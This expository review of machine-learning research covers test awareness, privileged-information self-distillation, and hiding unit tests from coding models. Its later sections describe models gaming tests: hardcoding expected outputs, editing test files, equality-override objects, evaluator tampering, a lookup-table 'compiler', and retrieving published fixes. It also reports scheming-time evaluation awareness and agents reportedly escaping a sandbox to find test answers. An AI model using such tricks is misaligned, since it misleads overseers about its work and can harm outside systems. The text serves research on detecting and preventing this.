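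Some of this success may come from cues about which model wrote a transcript, which have nothing to do with testing. Every model scored transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models. In a separate experiment on transcripts of real use alone, which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. Replacing the last few messages with new ones didn't remove the effect. A correction was available for only some of the models, and the range above doesn't include it.

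The measurements show how well models can recognise a test when asked, but a model may never consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, which assumes that the models answer honestly. Models do sometimes raise the question themselves. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite experiments in which changing a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its behaviour on safety tests. Developers therefore can't safely assume that a model will mistake a test for real use.

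### Secrets that a model can't work out

*Connecting the Dots* describes a hidden fact as a value z and the training documents as the output of a process that depends on z. In its experiment, z was the location of City 50337, and the documents gave distances that depended on it. Similarly, an author's words depend partly on the author's background, and the wording of a test depends on its being a test. In each case, a good enough model can work backwards from the text to the hidden fact.

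A random value can be different. Let Z be the hidden value, D everything the model learns from, and W the model's weights after training. If training has no other access to Z, then

I(Z; W) ≤ I(Z; D)

where I is *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Training can extract information about Z from D but can't create any. If designers choose Z at random and nothing in D depends on it, the right-hand side is zero, and no amount of intelligence will help the model guess. Its chance of guessing a random 20-bit key is about one in a million.

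Later historical events are an intermediate case, because text from before 1913 contains some information about what came next, but far too little to deduce most of the events in Luo and colleagues' test. But Christiano hopes for a training process too complex for the model to reason about. In that case, the model may have all the information it needs, and if so, the process stays hidden only while the model lacks the computing power to use that information.

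Even a random key can leak if designers keep using it. Each yes-or-no reward that depends on the key can reveal up to one bit, so 20 rewards could in principle reveal a 20-bit key. Designers can prevent this by drawing a new key each time. For example, they could have experts check 5% of a model's answers, chosen at random after the model has given them. The model can learn that the rate is 5%, but not which answers the experts will check. If the experts always checked the same topics, the model could learn which topics those were.

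Random checks hide which answers the experts will look at, but not how the experts think. If the experts also mistake birds for rain, their corrections will teach the model to report rain.

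## How much the teacher should see

Training problems often come with worked solutions. If designers train a model to copy the solutions by teacher-forcing, it gets no practice at continuing its own attempts. If they hold the solutions back and reward right answers, the model learns only whether each attempt succeeded. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the model writes attempts without seeing the solution, and a copy of the model that has seen it scores them.

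### One model as teacher and student

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, illustrate the method with a simple problem, finding the derivative of 3t² + 2t − 5 at t = 2. The student's prompt contains only the problem. The teacher's prompt adds a worked solution, which differentiates to 6t + 2 and gets 14. It also asks the teacher to understand this solution and then solve the problem in its own way. Training repeats four steps:

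1. The student writes an attempt from the problem alone.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and, at each point in it, gives a probability for every possible next token. It writes nothing itself.
3. The algorithm compares these probabilities with the student's at the same points.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer, and leaves the teacher's weights alone.

Let x be the problem, c the worked solution, and a₁, …, a_N the tokens of the student's attempt. With g for the teacher and f for the student, the loss is

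(1/N) × Σₙ KL( g(· given x, c, a₁…aₙ₋₁) ‖ f(· given x, a₁…aₙ₋₁) )

averaged over problems and attempts. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v. Suppose the student has written "6t +" and gives the next token a 60% chance of being "2" and a 40% chance of being "5". The teacher, having read the solution, gives 95% and 5%. The divergence is 0.48 bits, and training reduces it by moving the student's 60% towards 95%. This version, with the teacher's probabilities first, is the *forward* KL. Zhao and colleagues also cap how much any one token can add to the loss, because words of style otherwise outweigh the mathematics.

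Self-distillation takes little compute because it gives feedback on every token. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares several attempts at the same problem and provides no training signal if all of them succeed or all of them fail. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained models with each method for 50 steps on the same mathematics problems. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, self-distillation took 0.66 hours of processor time and raised accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0%, while GRPO took 114 hours and reached 37.1%. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, self-distillation lowered accuracy by two to three points and GRPO left it about the same.

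### Two doors

A teacher that knows more can give worse lessons. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −10. Listening at the doors gives −1 and reveals where the prize is. A teacher that already knows where the prize is opens that door without listening. The student sees two identical doors and a teacher that opens the left one half the time and the right one half the time.

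| Student's policy | Average earnings | Loss at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a door at random | 0 | 1 bit |
| Listens first 90% of the time, otherwise guesses | 8.1 | 4.3 bits |
| Always listens first | 9 | infinite |

The student with the lowest loss earns the least reward because it imitates a teacher that never listens. More generally, for a given student observation, let f(a) be the student's probability for action a, and let ḡ(a) be the teacher's, averaged over everything the student can't see. The student's expected forward KL is a constant minus Σ ḡ(a) log f(a). This KL is smallest when f = ḡ, so the best imitator reproduces the average of the teacher's choices, even where that average is a bad choice.

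Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved this result in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* and named the difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*. One version of their example has four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the student has to find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and only the teacher knows which one is good. A student that imitates the teacher picks among those three at random and gets an average reward of −2/3. Reinforcement learning afterwards is unlikely to fix this, because the student no longer tries the first door and would have to find the code by luck.

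One remedy is for the student to imitate the teacher selectively. An extra network learns to predict the teacher's action from what the student sees. The student imitates the teacher where this network predicts well and learns from reward elsewhere. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) starts from the observation that an informed expert never demonstrates exploration. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) changes the teacher instead, keeping its choices within a fixed distance of what it would do without the extra information. The constrained teacher performs worse, but the student can imitate it more closely.

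Even a perfect teacher may teach the student nothing. *PAST* (2026) gives an example in which a student writes a string of random bits and succeeds only if they are all the same. With ten bits, it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher sees the student's whole attempt in advance and predicts the attempt's last bit at every position. If the teacher wrote a string itself, all the bits would match, so it would always succeed. But the student's earlier bits give no information about its last bit, so the teacher's predictions average 50% for 0 and 50% for 1. The student started with the same probabilities, so training doesn't change them.

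Some designers use the *reverse* KL, KL(f ‖ g). The best imitator then follows the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities, which favours actions that the teacher always gives some probability. If the teacher gives the right door 97%, listening 2% and the wrong door 1%, the student listens 2% of the time under forward KL and about 9% under reverse KL, which is still far too rarely. Reverse KL is also not reliably better in practice. Li and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 30.3 points, compared with 4.4 for forward KL, but raised the accuracy of a version of OLMo-3 by 3.0 points, compared with 1.3.

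Mathematics differs from the door example because the student could in principle work out everything important in a worked solution from what it sees, as it could with a pathologist's report on a biopsy. But a real student has to choose its next token before it has worked out the rest, so the answer is effectively hidden from it, and checking a doubtful step serves the same purpose as listening at the door. The student also can't tell from the problem which of several valid methods the reference solution uses.

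### What a reference adds

A student may improve for reasons other than the solution its teacher sees. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested this with AMPLE-MATH, a collection of 5,319 problems, each with six views of its solution that all end in the same answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with each view, and also with no reference.

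| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Average length in tokens | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 |
| The answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| The central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| The key steps in order | 284 | 2.80 |
| A clean solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
| The full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.38 |

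A teacher that saw no reference still produced more than half of the best gain. Even the clean solution's 1.30-point advantage over no reference is uncertain, because it is not statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing six views. The full trace was over nine times as long as the clean solution but did no better than the bare answer.

A teacher with no reference can still teach because Qwen3 models have a *thinking* mode, in which they reason at length before answering, that can be turned off. In this experiment the student trained with thinking off while the teacher had it on, so their predictions differed even when both saw the same prompt. All the students had thinking on during the test. The gains were largest on problems that the untrained model had never solved in four attempts with thinking off, but solved 62% of the time with it on. Zhang and colleagues suggest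 that training made existing abilities easier to reach.

Li and colleagues found much the same when they paired a direct student with a thinking teacher. Averaged over three sizes of Qwen3, accuracy with thinking on rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher had the solution, and to 55.4% when it did not. Zhao and colleagues also used this pairing. Any study that does so needs a comparison student whose teacher did not have the solution, to show whether the solution contributed to the gain.

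A stricter control is to give the teacher a correct solution to a different problem. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) used this control with Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues used it with five models, with the teacher and student in the same mode. The rows use different tests, so results are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Untrained | Correct solution | Another problem's solution | No reference |
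|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and Tessier, teacher answers directly | 35.6 | 59.5 | 67.6 | not tested |
| Shrestha and Tessier, teacher thinks | 35.6 | 59.4 | not tested | 60.3 |
| Li and colleagues, attempts of up to 256 tokens | 49.6 | 50.5 | 48.9 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues, attempts of up to 1,024 tokens | 49.6 | 48.6 | 48.5 | not tested |

The large gains in the first two rows probably come from ability the model already had. Shrestha and Tessier tested their students with thinking off. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the student taught with the wrong solutions rose from 25.0% to 71.9%, but the untrained model already scores about 75% with thinking on. A teacher with an irrelevant solution still has to work on the problem itself, which may be why its student improved more. The experiment doesn't establish this, and Shrestha and Tessier trained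 each student only once. With science problems, correct and mismatched solutions gave almost the same average at 8 billion parameters, 53.3% and 53.7%.

When Li and colleagues gave the teacher only a final answer, wrong answers also worked for Qwen3-1.7B. It reached 39.9% with correct integers and 42.2% with integers they had altered by a fixed rule. OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse with both kinds of answer.

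A correct reference can help, but usually by less than the raw gain suggests. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each clean solution with one of the same length from another problem, accuracy fell by about two points, to roughly the level of a student trained with no reference. In a second model family, SmolLM3, the full trace added two points over no reference at step 50, although every SmolLM3 student had fallen below the untrained model by step 100. For the two smaller Qwen3 models, Shrestha and Tessier found that the correct solution helped a thinking teacher on some competition mathematics. On science problems, it did not help at 4 billion parameters and hurt at 1.7 billion.

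### Hints without answers

Designers could also show the teacher less of the solution. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a large model rewrite each reference solution as three kinds of hint, none of which was allowed to contain the answer. The first names a strategy, the second describes how to look at the problem without committing to a method, and the third gives only the problem type. For the derivative above, the strategy might be "use the power rule" and the problem type "derivative of a polynomial". The hints averaged between 18 and 39 tokens, compared with 657 for a full solution.

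| What the teacher saw | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Framing | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points at 4 billion parameters and 1.6 at 8 billion, but the full solution did best at 1.7 billion. Tian and colleagues suggest that a small model needs to see a method carried out because it can't reconstruct the method from a hint. They suggest that a larger model can, and that showing it the full solution ties its advice to one derivation.

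These figures make the hints look slightly better than they are, because each exam's score comes from the best of eight checkpoints, chosen by performance on that exam. Tian and colleagues repeated the comparison with three training runs for the framing and category hints. Averaged over all checkpoints, both hints beat the full solution by about 1.0 point at 4 billion parameters and by 0.5 to 0.6 at 8 billion. They did not repeat the strategy hint, which had scored highest at 8 billion. The comparison also pairs a direct student with a thinking teacher, who might help even without a reference, but no student was trained that way. A hint as thin as "derivative of a polynomial" may therefore do well mainly because it interferes little with the teacher's thinking.

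*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026) gave the teacher the model's own shortest correct attempt at a problem to use while scoring the opening of the model's longest wrong one. With this added to GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 65.6%, compared with 64.8% when the teacher saw reference solutions. Smaller models did better with the reference solutions, probably because their own correct attempts were less reliable. This agrees with Tian and colleagues on the effect of model size. An advantage of the method is that the teacher's scores draw on a solution the student has already produced.

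Designers would like to choose a reference without training a student on each one. How far the reference moves the teacher's predictions is a poor guide. Tian and colleagues found that the full solution moved them furthest at every size, including the two at which hints worked better, and Li and colleagues found that the initial KL did not predict whether training would help. How much the reference helps the teacher solve the problem is also a poor guide, according to *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), which tested 16 kinds of privileged information on three sets of tasks for AI agents. An answer in the prompt lets the teacher score well without giving the student anything it can use. A better predictor was whether the teacher's disagreement was concentrated on the steps where the student went wrong, and choosing references by this measure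 beat choosing at random.

### Long reasoning and self-checking

The results so far mostly come from students that answered directly in training. When Zhang and colleagues let the student reason at length instead, training with the same teacher and references had made its performance worse at step 50. This happened whether the teacher saw the answer, the clean solution or the full trace, and in both model families where they tested it. However, the comparison changes several things at once. For example, the training loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which is all of a short answer but only the opening of a long one.

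Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) had already reported such losses in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They trained five models that reason at length, using a teacher that saw full solutions, and all five got worse at competition mathematics. The smallest model's score fell the most, from 37.2% to 30.8%. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports a similar drop of 8 to 11 points for Qwen3-4B. The drop largely disappeared when the student trained with thinking turned off.

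Kaur and colleagues' best evidence against showing the teacher the solution comes from a comparison using a separate, larger teacher. When this teacher saw only the problem, the smallest student improved to 39.2%. When it also saw the solution, the student fell to 35.0%. Training attempts had the same length limit in both cases, so short attempts can't fully explain the difference. Giving the teacher only the final answer harmed the student less than giving it the full solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, also attributes the harm to the kind of privileged information, not to self-distillation as such.

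The students lost the benefit of thinking longer. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer they matched or beat the untrained models, but with 32,000 or more they matched them or fell behind. Kaur and colleagues suspect that the informed teacher had discouraged the students from checking their work. They scored the same student attempt with and without the solution in the teacher's prompt. In one attempt that ended in the right answer, the student wrote "but" at a point where it reconsidered, and the teacher with the solution gave that word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student had. After training with the larger teacher, the student wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens if the teacher was informed and 3.8 times if it was not, compared with 3.9 before training.

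We would expect this from the two doors, since a teacher that has the answer gains nothing by stopping to check. Kaur and colleagues add that their measurements do not establish why accuracy fell.

Two later studies give reasons for doubt. Zhang and colleagues found that the informed teacher also discouraged words such as "wait" in short, direct attempts, where training helped, so discouragement alone doesn't distinguish the cases that went well from those that went badly. When they removed or reduced the loss on those words, accuracy did not improve, and the students used the words about as often as before. Tian and colleagues compared students taught with hints to students taught with full solutions. Hints were associated with more backtracking in the smallest model but less in the two larger ones, the only ones that hints had helped.

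In *Steering the Teacher*, however, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjusted the teacher's internal state as it scored, so that it favoured reconsidering and avoided mentioning the solution. Students trained this way reconsidered as often as the untrained model and were more accurate than students of an ordinary informed teacher.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues changed the loss only for students that answered directly, while Kaur and colleagues found the harm in students that reasoned at length. Zhang and colleagues also note that removing a penalty for "wait" is a weaker measure than encouraging the student to reconsider. However, Chen and colleagues changed two of the teacher's habits at once, so their gain may not come from reconsidering. The missing experiment would restore only self-checking in students that train on long reasoning. Until someone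 runs it, we can say only that lost self-checking probably contributes to the damage.

### π-Distill

The most favourable results come from agents, which are models that act through software tools. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, wanted to train smaller models on the work of a leading one. Companies often hide their best models' reasoning and show only the actions. In a customer-service task, the actions might be looking up a customer's id from an email address and then fetching the order. Penaloza and colleagues gave the teacher a record of the leading model's actions in one of three forms: the full tool calls, only the names of the tools, or a hint that the smaller model had written after reading the record.

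Their main method, *π-Distill*, trains teacher and student together, as one set of weights with two prompts. The teacher acts, and training maximises

α × J(teacher) + (1 − α) × J(student)

J(teacher) is the teacher's average reward minus β × KL(teacher ‖ student), which penalises the teacher for behaviour that is unlikely under the student. J(student) rewards the student for giving high probability to the teacher's successful actions, with a similar penalty. Only the student trains directly if α is 0, while if α is 1, only the teacher does and the student improves through the weights they share.

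The penalty can change what an informed teacher does at the two doors. Suppose the student listens 90% of the time and opens each door 5% of the time. The teacher earns 10 by opening the right door immediately, or 9 by listening first. Under the penalty, its best policy weights each choice by the student's probability times exp(reward/β), so it favours listening once β exceeds about 0.35. But if the student seldom listens, the penalty does little to make the teacher listen.

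Penaloza and colleagues also tried a version in which the student acts, receives the real reward, and is penalized for departing from the teacher. They also call this on-policy self-distillation, but Zhao and colleagues' method of that name has no reward. In the doors example, the reward makes listening the better choice as long as the penalty is small, because a student that listens gets 9 and one that guesses gets nothing.

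On travel-planning and customer-service benchmarks, π-Distill beat the usual approach of training a model to imitate the leading model's outputs and then applying reinforcement learning, even when those outputs included the full reasoning. This held for three models from two families, and the gains carried over to other tool-using tasks. The version in which the student acts did as well only in some cases. For π-Distill, the best references helped the teacher while keeping its behavior close to the student's.

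Privileged information suits these tasks partly because small models rarely complete them unaided, which leaves few successes to learn from. The mathematics students, by contrast, could often solve their problems already. The record is also unusually suitable because the leading model made it without privileged information, so it includes the lookups. A teacher that follows the record will look up the customer's id before using it, which shows the student how to get the id. If the teacher were instead given a finished order form, it could skip the lookups, and the student might well learn to invent order numbers.

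### Accuracy and what the student learned

A higher score doesn't reveal whether the student learned a method from the solution, recovered one it already had, or picked up something else. Shrestha and Tessier tried to tell these apart by splitting the difference between teacher and student into two parts:

log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S)

Here T is the teacher's prediction with the reference, N is its prediction without one, and S is the student's prediction. The gap between teacher and student, T − S, is the sum of two parts. The first, T − N, is what the reference contributes, and the second, N − S, is what the teacher would have taught anyway. For a thinking teacher on mathematics, a combination of these parts accounted for 94% of the squared change in the student's predictions during training. But the figure was 96% when both parts were computed with a different problem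 in the teacher's prompt, so a high figure doesn't show that the two parts fully explain what the student learned.

The student had therefore moved in a direction that the teacher's predictions share across problems. This could mean that the student recovered thinking habits, but it could also reflect a change in style. A closer match to the correct reference also didn't mean a better student. Among the models with thinking teachers, the match exceeded its control by the largest margin in the smallest model trained on science problems, but students trained without any reference scored higher in that setting.

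Students' writing sometimes gives plainer evidence. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that students who saw only the question at test time produced phrases such as "the given solution". Chen and colleagues observed students citing a missing reference to justify a step. The students learned to refer to a solution from a teacher that had one. If the step happens to be right, an accuracy test scores the answer the same as if the student had worked the step out.

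## Hiding tests from coding models

Programmers check code with *unit tests*, short programs that run the code on a chosen input and compare the output with an expected value. When designers train a coding model by reinforcement learning, they often reward it for code that passes these tests. The tests contain part of the answer, so designers have to decide whether to show them to the model.

Seeing the tests can help even a model that doesn't cheat. Suppose the task is to return the median of a list, and the description gives no rule for lists of even length. Most programs average the middle two numbers, but some return the lower one. A test that expects 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 shows that the user wants the average. Hiding the tests removes information needed for the task, as hiding a car's speed did.

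The model can also pass the same test by *special-casing*. It can write a function that returns 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0 for every other list, without computing any medians. If the model can edit the test file, it can delete the test. Designers can decide separately whether the model may read the tests, whether it may edit them, whether it learns the results while it works, and whether its reward depends on them.

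### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is often hard to tell whether a program passed its tests without cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making some tests wrong on purpose. One task is to count the integers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, the answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test expects 3. Models were instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any model whose program passed had violated its instructions.

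Zhong and colleagues altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and 103 self-contained puzzles from LiveCodeBench. In the one-off version, they changed a single expected value in the tests. In the conflicting version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one, so any program written without cheating would fail one of the two. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles. Besides editing tests and special-casing, models wrote objects that count as equal to anything, and functions that counted their own calls to return a different answer the second time.

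The researchers then varied access to the SWE-bench tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but models also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Read-only access restored performance on those tasks and prevented models from editing the tests, which was the main way Claude Opus 4.1 cheated. It did not prevent special-casing or the trick with equality.

The near-zero rate is partly a result of the experiment's design, because a model that has never seen the altered test has no reason to return 3 when the right answer is 2. Hiding the tests removed the opportunity to cheat in this way, so the low rate is weak evidence that the models had become less inclined to cheat.

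Letting models report a faulty task also worked well, at least for OpenAI's models. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for human attention, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option reduced honest performance only slightly, and the tests stayed visible. GPT-5 also cheated less under stricter instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles, it cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test.

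Accidental faults in tests also seem to provoke cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 LiveCodeBench problems with editable tests. Nine turned out to have tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules.

| Agent | Hardcoded answers, 9 faulty problems | Hardcoded answers, 145 sound problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 4 | 1 |
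| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2 | 0 |

Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the difference is large and appears in all three agents. Designers may therefore prevent much special-casing by repairing their tests, without hiding anything.

Zhong and colleagues changed what trained models could see while they worked, without updating their weights, so none of this shows what hiding tests does to a model in training.

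### The gap between visible and held-out tests

A common compromise is to show the model some tests and hold others back. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used this to measure how far visible tests overstate the quality of a program. They set coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features in ways that the description already requires. The measure is

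gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

On one task, the agents had to build a database. The visible tests separately checked joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a held-out test combined all three in one query. One agent wrote a separate handler for each operation. Its database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the grouping code couldn't find columns added by the join.

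The most extreme case involved a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up each program in it. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Codex was working inside a search procedure that keeps the candidate with the best visible score, so the search discarded the genuine compiler in favour of the table.

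Zhao and colleagues call the measure the "reward hacking gap", which is misleading, since they found that deliberate exploits like the table were rare. Most of the gap came from programs like the database, whose parts worked separately but not together. A programmer who had run out of time might leave the same kind of gap. The gap still matters to anyone who relies on visible tests, because nearly every agent passed nearly all of them. It also tended to be larger on bigger tasks. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

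Showing the agents harder tests did not reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that richer tests help an agent that could build the right program but had no signal to do so, and can widen the gap when combining the features is too hard for the agent.

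How designers choose held-out tests matters as much as whether they have any. Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and found that they detected cheating poorly. Three of Claude Code's solutions passed every visible and held-out test with a heuristic that doesn't solve the problem in general. For example, if the right answer is 0 for almost every large input in a problem's tests, a program that always returns 0 for large inputs will probably pass both sets. Held-out pictures of stars and moons failed to expose the position rule for the same reason. SpecBench's held-out tests are more informative because they differ in kind from the visible ones.

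Held-out tests also raised false alarms, because some programs that weren't cheating failed on a rare case. Language models that read the code did better in Gabor and colleagues' experiment. The best made no mistakes on the sound problems, though only 12 of the solutions were real cases of misbehaviour. Language models are less reliable on larger programs. Claude models caught 86–89% of the cheating on Zhong and colleagues' LiveCodeBench puzzles but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. They sometimes accepted excuses, such as the claim that the wrong behaviour kept the code compatible with older versions.

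### Training with tests the model can edit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number game to study how cheating develops in training. The model has to combine the numbers it is given to reach a target. For example, it can use 2, 3 and 7 to make 13 with 2 × 3 + 7. One file holds the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and a second file holds the test. The model can rewrite both, and its reward depends on whether the test passes. The researchers separately check the answer against the original problem, so they know exactly when the model has cheated.

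Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the game. The researchers then fine-tuned those six, before reinforcement learning, on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200. That was enough for some of the models to learn to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated after the fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning it cheated on 96% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to cheat after the same treatment.

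When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems. This is good evidence that the examples introduced the behaviour and that reinforcement learning amplified it.

The behaviour also carried over to ordinary programming. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the researchers showed the models up to three tests per exercise and hid the rest. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that did so by copying expected values or returning fixed answers rose from 4% before training to 41% after for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model classified the solutions, and it agreed moderately to substantially with human reviewers. Qwen2.5-7B had learned to overwrite the test file in the number game, so it carried over a general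 habit of satisfying the test by any available means rather than one particular trick.

Khalifa and colleagues did not try hiding the test file, though they acknowledge that doing so would rule out the exploit they studied. It might not have stopped Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. That model left the test file untouched and changed the target in the other file to a number it could reach, which a model can do without seeing the test.

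Penalising tampering worked better. It suppressed cheating in the game while the model kept improving at honest play, and the cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15% with larger penalties. Designers can detect this kind of tampering just by comparing the files before and after. Inoculation prompting and recontextualisation are alternatives that leave the tests visible, though inoculation reduced honest performance more than the penalty did here.

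### Hidden tests as the reward

Hidden tests still influence what a model learns if its reward depends on them, because training makes passing attempts more likely whether or not the model was shown the tests. Hiding them has the advantage that special-casing the visible tests no longer earns reward. If the search in SpecBench had selected programs by their held-out test results, it would have kept the genuine compiler and discarded the table. But a trick that works on any test earns as much reward as before.

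Training can make a coding model rely on a trick even if the model never sees the tests. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a task use a trick that always passes, and its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Designers repeatedly train the model to imitate its own passing attempts. Attempts with the trick are five times as likely to pass, so each round multiplies the odds of the trick by five. If honest attempts keep passing 20% of the time, the trick's share of attempts grows from 1% to about 5%, 20%, 56% and then 86%.

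Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that models can learn to fool an evaluator even when its tests are hidden from them. They gave four open models programming problems without the test file, which the evaluator added only after each model had submitted its code. Three tricks fool this evaluator: ending the test run early with a signal that means success, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a configuration file that reports failures as passes. None requires knowing what the tests contain. After 500 steps of training, all four models passed the evaluator more often than they passed a stricter one that the researchers used only for checking, and the three tricks accounted for most of the difference.

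The models had earlier read synthetic documents about the testing environment, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have found the tricks unaided. But commercial models also read a lot about testing software in ordinary pretraining. The strict evaluator blocks all three tricks by running the submitted code in a separate process and comparing its output as plain text. Against this kind of hack, isolating the evaluator from the submitted code helps more than hiding the tests.

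Developers of commercial models do more to block shortcuts, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes the shortcuts that remain. The team builds training tasks from bug fixes on GitHub. It removes later versions of the code from each task's history, since these could reveal the fix, and turns off internet access where the task doesn't need it. It then reviewed attempts by one of its models under these restrictions.

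| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the code's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Looking for the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

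The Qwen Team takes the low pass rates in the middle rows as a sign that hardening had made these behaviours less rewarding. The rates could also be low because models resort to these behaviours mainly on tasks they find difficult. The last two rows are more worrying for designers who rely on hiding tests, because a model that finds the published fix can pass without seeing any tests, and attempts that retrieved the solution passed more often than average.

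NIST, the American standards institute, calls this kind of cheating *solution contamination*, in which an agent solves a test using information that the test's designers did not mean it to have. Hiding an answer can lead an agent to search for it. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

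The Qwen Team responded by monitoring the model's behaviour as well as its results during reinforcement learning. They used a monitor to check each attempt's commands, file edits and network traffic, and penalised actions such as opening the original fix. Reviewers regularly looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. On average across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the model solved with a flagged shortcut was 28.57% without the monitor and 0.56% with it. The share it solved with no flagged shortcut was 40.22% without the monitor and 60.53% with it.

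The total pass rate was therefore lower with the monitor (61% instead of 69%), although the model did far more honest work. A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated. But both shares depend on the monitor's verdicts, which count any shortcut it misses as honest work. The constant additions to the list suggest that, without them, training would eventually have favoured such shortcuts.

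### What a wrong hidden test teaches

A hidden test can be wrong. Suppose the task description asks for the average of the middle two numbers, but a hidden test expects the lower one. Every program that follows the description fails. If 5% of the model's attempts return the lower number, only those can earn a reward, and training makes this misreading more common. If none do, the model learns nothing from the task and the attempts waste computing power. The Qwen Team found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely than others to be faulty.

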